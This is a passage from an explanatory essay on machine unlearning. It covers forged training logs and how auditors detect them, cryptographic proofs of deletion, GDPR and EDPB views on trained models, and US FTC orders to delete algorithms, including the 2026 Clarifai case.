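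Forging is a weaker objection to the definition of exact unlearning, which depends on how often retraining would produce each model, not just whether it could. If a record changes those frequencies, leaving the model unchanged fails the definition, even when a forged history exists. Thudi and colleagues reply that the developer could also choose how often to draw each replacement batch, so that the whole distribution of models matches. But that would be a different training procedure, and the definition holds the procedure fixed.

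The definition therefore still holds, but inspecting one model can't show whether a developer has met it. This supports Thudi and colleagues' main conclusion, that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm it ran. Certified removal has the same limit, because its proof applies only if the company ran the algorithm.

### Training logs as evidence

A *proof of learning* is one way to document an algorithm's run. The developer logs saved parameters (*checkpoints*), the batches used between them, and settings such as the learning rate. An auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the step with the logged batch, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. The auditor has to tolerate a small distance because different computers round numbers differently.

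Proofs of learning were designed to show who trained a model. A thief who has only the final parameters would find it very hard to invent a whole training log that leads to them. A developer who wants to fake a deletion has a much easier task, because it already has the genuine log and needs to alter only the steps that used the record.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. For a step that had used a chosen image, they drew many random batches from the other images and kept the one whose update came closest to the saved checkpoint. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance from the checkpoint was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Swapping single images in the best batch reduced the distance only slightly.

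Larger batches helped far more, because their averages vary less. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the update from a single record and $b$ is the batch size, the probability that a random batch's average update lies at least $\varepsilon$ away from the overall mean is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two batches that are close to the mean are close to each other, so either can replace the other.

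Whether a distance of 10⁻⁶ would fool an auditor depends on how large honest errors are. Thudi and colleagues didn't measure that.

### How well forgeries hold up

Honest errors arise when a training step is recomputed because a computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) recorded the training of four networks, with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters, and recomputed every step ten times.

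For a LeNet network with batches of 1,000, recomputing a genuine training step gave an error of about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics chip and 10⁻⁷ on another type. The errors in Thudi and colleagues' forged steps, on a similar network, were therefore 10 to 100 times too large to pass as rounding errors. When Suliman and colleagues had to replace every example in a batch, the errors in the forged steps were at least 10,000 times larger than those in genuine steps in the two more precise number formats they tested, and about 100 times larger in the least precise.

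Forgery is harder for an auditor to detect when the request is to delete one record, because the forger can keep the rest of the batch. Here the forged errors ranged from about the size of honest ones to nearly 100,000 times larger, depending on the model's loss on the record. Once the model predicts a record well, the record's gradient is small, and any other record with a small gradient can replace it. Good replacements are scarce early in training, when losses are high. Since the forger has to replace the record in every epoch, an auditor may be able to detect the forgery in the early steps.

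Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed auditor can easily detect existing attacks. Their evidence is strong for large deletions but weaker for one typical record in a large batch.

The auditor also has to choose a tolerance. Suppose the auditor allows errors of up to 10⁻⁸, which is what recomputation produces on the auditor's own chips. An honest developer who used another type of chip could be off by as much as 10⁻⁶ and fail. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ would let this developer pass, but might also let through forgeries like those of Thudi and colleagues.

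Baluta and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, avoid the choice by allowing no error. They give conditions that an auditor can check efficiently and that rule out any other set of samples producing exactly the same step. Every checkpoint they sampled met these conditions, including some classed as forgeable under the earlier method. They also found that small errors grow during later training until the final models differ noticeably. But an auditor can demand zero error only with the original software and hardware. Suliman and colleagues got zero error on the same type of chip after switching off an optimization that changes the order of additions, but not on a different type.

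The example with gradients of 2 and 4 makes exact forging look easier than it is. A real gradient has one entry per parameter, so for the LeNet network a replacement batch has to match 61,706 averages at once. Suliman and colleagues prove that in a fully connected network, two different examples with ordinary labels never have exactly the same gradient. For batches of $b$ examples with $d$ numbers each, and a first layer of $d_1$ units, they prove that infinitely many altered batches share the original's gradient if

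$$d\,b > d_1(d + b)$$

With images of 784 pixels, batches of 32 and a first layer of 8 units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so exact forgeries exist. With 100 units, the right side rises to 81,600 and the proof no longer guarantees that any exist. Most forgeries contain impossible values, such as pixels brighter than white, so an auditor would reject them. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid forgery is computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it.

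In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) examine how rare forgeries are among all possible records. Under certain assumptions, the volume of records whose gradient matches a target to within $\varepsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $r$ counts directions in which changing the record barely changes the gradient. If $d - r$ is 10, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the bound 100,000 times smaller. They infer that a forger would have to use very unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. Such tests work best against invented records. Thudi and colleagues' forger used genuine images from the same collection, so checking the size of the errors is a better way to detect the forgery than checking how the images look.

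All of these checks require the log, and most must also account for the hardware. None of them can prove removal from the final parameters alone.

### What a proof would cost

Checking a complete log means repeating the training, which Suliman and colleagues consider impossible in some cases, such as large language models trained on web-scale data. Storing the log is also a problem. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take about 1,400 terabytes.

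An auditor could recompute a random sample of the training steps, but this is a poor way to catch a forgery that involves only one record. If the record appeared once in each of ten epochs, only ten steps are false. Recomputing 1% of all steps would find at least one of them about 10% of the time. Finding one 90% of the time would require recomputing about a fifth of the steps.

The log also contains the training data, so a company that keeps the original log to prove a deletion still has the record it promised to delete.

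*Verifiable computation* could solve part of this. The developer's training run also produces a cryptographic proof that this program, applied to this data, gave this model. Others can check the proof without repeating the run, and a *zero-knowledge* proof lets them do so without seeing the data. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposes a scheme in which, after each round of deletions, the developer publishes a *commitment*, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the contents of its dataset without revealing them. The developer then proves that it updated the model correctly and that no record has dropped off the list of deleted ones. Each person who asked for a deletion also gets a proof that their record is absent from the training set. All users check the update, which duplicates a lot of work.

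A proof of correct computation doesn't by itself rule out forging. In the example with one weight, the batch with gradients of 1 and 5 does lower the weight by 0.3, so a proof of that step would be valid even though the developer chose the batch dishonestly. Thudi and colleagues therefore also want controls on where the data comes from, though they doubt that any set of rules could easily exclude every forgery. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines zero-knowledge proofs with defences against two known attacks. In one, the developer controls the supposedly random choice of batches, and in the other, the developer replaces a deleted record with the most similar one of the same class.

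Thudi and colleagues expect verification to be too expensive for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator could do it for them.

### "Never learned" and "removed"

Suppose Ada Quill, the invented novelist, asks a developer about her private letters. One developer might answer, "The model never learned your data," and another, "We removed it." The first answer could mean that the letters weren't in the training data, or that they were but had no effect. These are different claims and need different records:

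| Claim | Records that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The letters were never in training | A commitment to the dataset from before training, filtering records, and a log or proof that connects the dataset to the released model | Copies under another name, or an earlier model that trained on the letters |
| The letters were in training but taught the model nothing | Comparisons between several models trained with and without them, including effects on other predictions | Effects that the comparisons missed |
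| The developer removed their influence | The forget set, the code and random seeds, a log or proof of the removal, and a fingerprint of the model now in use | Copies missing from the forget set, or old models still in use |

A developer that commits to its dataset and the random seed for its batches before training can't pick convenient replacements for them later. If it lists its training data only after receiving a complaint, it could leave out the letters and forge a log to support the list. Suliman and colleagues point out that a developer could use such a log to reject the result of a membership inference test.

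The claim that the letters taught the model nothing is the weakest of the three for Quill's purposes. It implies that the developer used the letters, which may be what she objects to. A wrong answer about the letters wouldn't support the claim, since a model can store a fact it fails to recall.

Removal is easiest to document when the procedure repeats some training without the deleted data. With SISA, for example, an auditor has to check only the affected shards. When a developer uses gradient ascent or a similar method instead, even a perfect log proves only that the developer ran the method, not that it removed anything.

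Similar disputes arise over copyright. Baluta has presented the test for unforgeable steps as a way for courts to decide whether a company trained on an artist's work. A company might also retrain without the work, show that the new model still produces similar images, and argue that the work made no difference. Bogen and colleagues think this argument is wrong because copies or derivatives of the work may remain in the training data. Nor does a difference between the two models' images prove that the work mattered, since two models trained on the same data can produce different images.

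### What European law requires

The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR has exceptions, such as when the public interest requires keeping the data. Many papers on unlearning assume that the right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues stress that this is still debated. They think that requiring a whole model to be deleted at one person's request would probably interpret the right too broadly, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data.

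In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued an opinion on AI models. The Irish authority had asked when a model counts as anonymous, when a company may rely on its "legitimate interest" to develop and use one, and what happens if the company processed personal data unlawfully during development.

Anonymity matters because the GDPR covers only personal data. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the EDPB says that models trained on personal data aren't always anonymous, and that authorities should consider, among other things, how likely it is that someone could extract the data. Attempts to extract information from a model are more relevant to its anonymity than its training history is, so a model could count as anonymous even though a person's record had influenced it. The law firm A&O Shearman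 explains that if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the earlier breach should not make later use unlawful, as long as that use involves no personal data.

Authorities can choose from several measures when a company has broken the law in developing a model. Fox Rothschild (2024) lists fines, temporary limits on processing, and erasure of part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. Erasing the model must be proportionate, which depends partly on whether it could be retrained. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* also lists an order to retrain the model. Velli (2024) notes that the EDPB connects unlawful processing with Article 17, under which the people affected can ask for erasure themselves.

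An order to retrain a model without certain data corresponds closely to exact unlearning, but an order to erase records from a dataset does not, because it leaves the trained model unchanged.

### Where the law and the methods diverge

Bogen and colleagues describe several ways that unlearning differs from what people expect of it. Suppression probably wouldn't satisfy a law that explicitly demanded removal, and removal doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing the data. A model retrained without someone's phone number may still generate that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's own photos of the character.

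The method also cannot control how people use a model. As with filtered models, a user can put the missing information back into the prompt.

Even a company willing to retrain has to decide what to delete. If someone asks it to remove all pictures of them, the request might cover family photos or pictures in which they appear in the background. Training data usually isn't sorted by person, and the tools for finding such pictures make mistakes. California's privacy law also limits the time available, giving businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, or 90 with an extension. A developer that retrains every month could handle all recent requests in one run within that time, but one that trains a large model once a year could not.

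Some legal duties require less than removal. In 2019, the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to remove certain links from the EU versions of its search engine, but the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a regulator could apply a similar test of reasonable effort to suppression by an AI model, looking at how hard it is to extract the information. But suppression can conflict with deletion, because a filter that blocks a person's address may need to store that address.

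They don't expect technical methods to improve greatly soon, and advise judges and regulators to decide what counts as a reasonable best effort for each purpose. This would make the law easier to follow, but it would also make good records more important, because a regulator that accepts imperfect results has to be able to see what the company tried.

### Orders to delete models in the United States

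The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes avoided the problem of partial removal by requiring companies to delete whole models built on data they should not have used. CyberScoop calls this *algorithm disgorgement*. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes an early order over data illegally collected from Facebook users, which covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. In January 2021, a settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy all models and algorithms developed with illegally collected user data. A year later the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so.

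Such orders are simple to state, because nobody has to separate one person's influence from another's. But a phrase like "in whole or in part" could also cover later models. If a developer starts a new model from the weights of an old one, or trains it on the old one's outputs, the new model may also come partly from the forbidden data. To comply, the company needs a record of which models were built from which.

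In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The agency may therefore use these remedies less often.

A case from spring 2026 shows how little evidence of removal the public may get. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos and demographic data to Clarifai, which wanted to train facial-recognition models. In a settlement with the FTC in late March 2026, OkCupid and its parent company agreed not to misrepresent their privacy policies. The agency did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data, including 3 million photos. On April 16, Clarifai told Representative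 Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the data.

If that is true, Clarifai went further than any unlearning method would have. But Reuters mentions no outside inspection, and the company didn't respond when asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.
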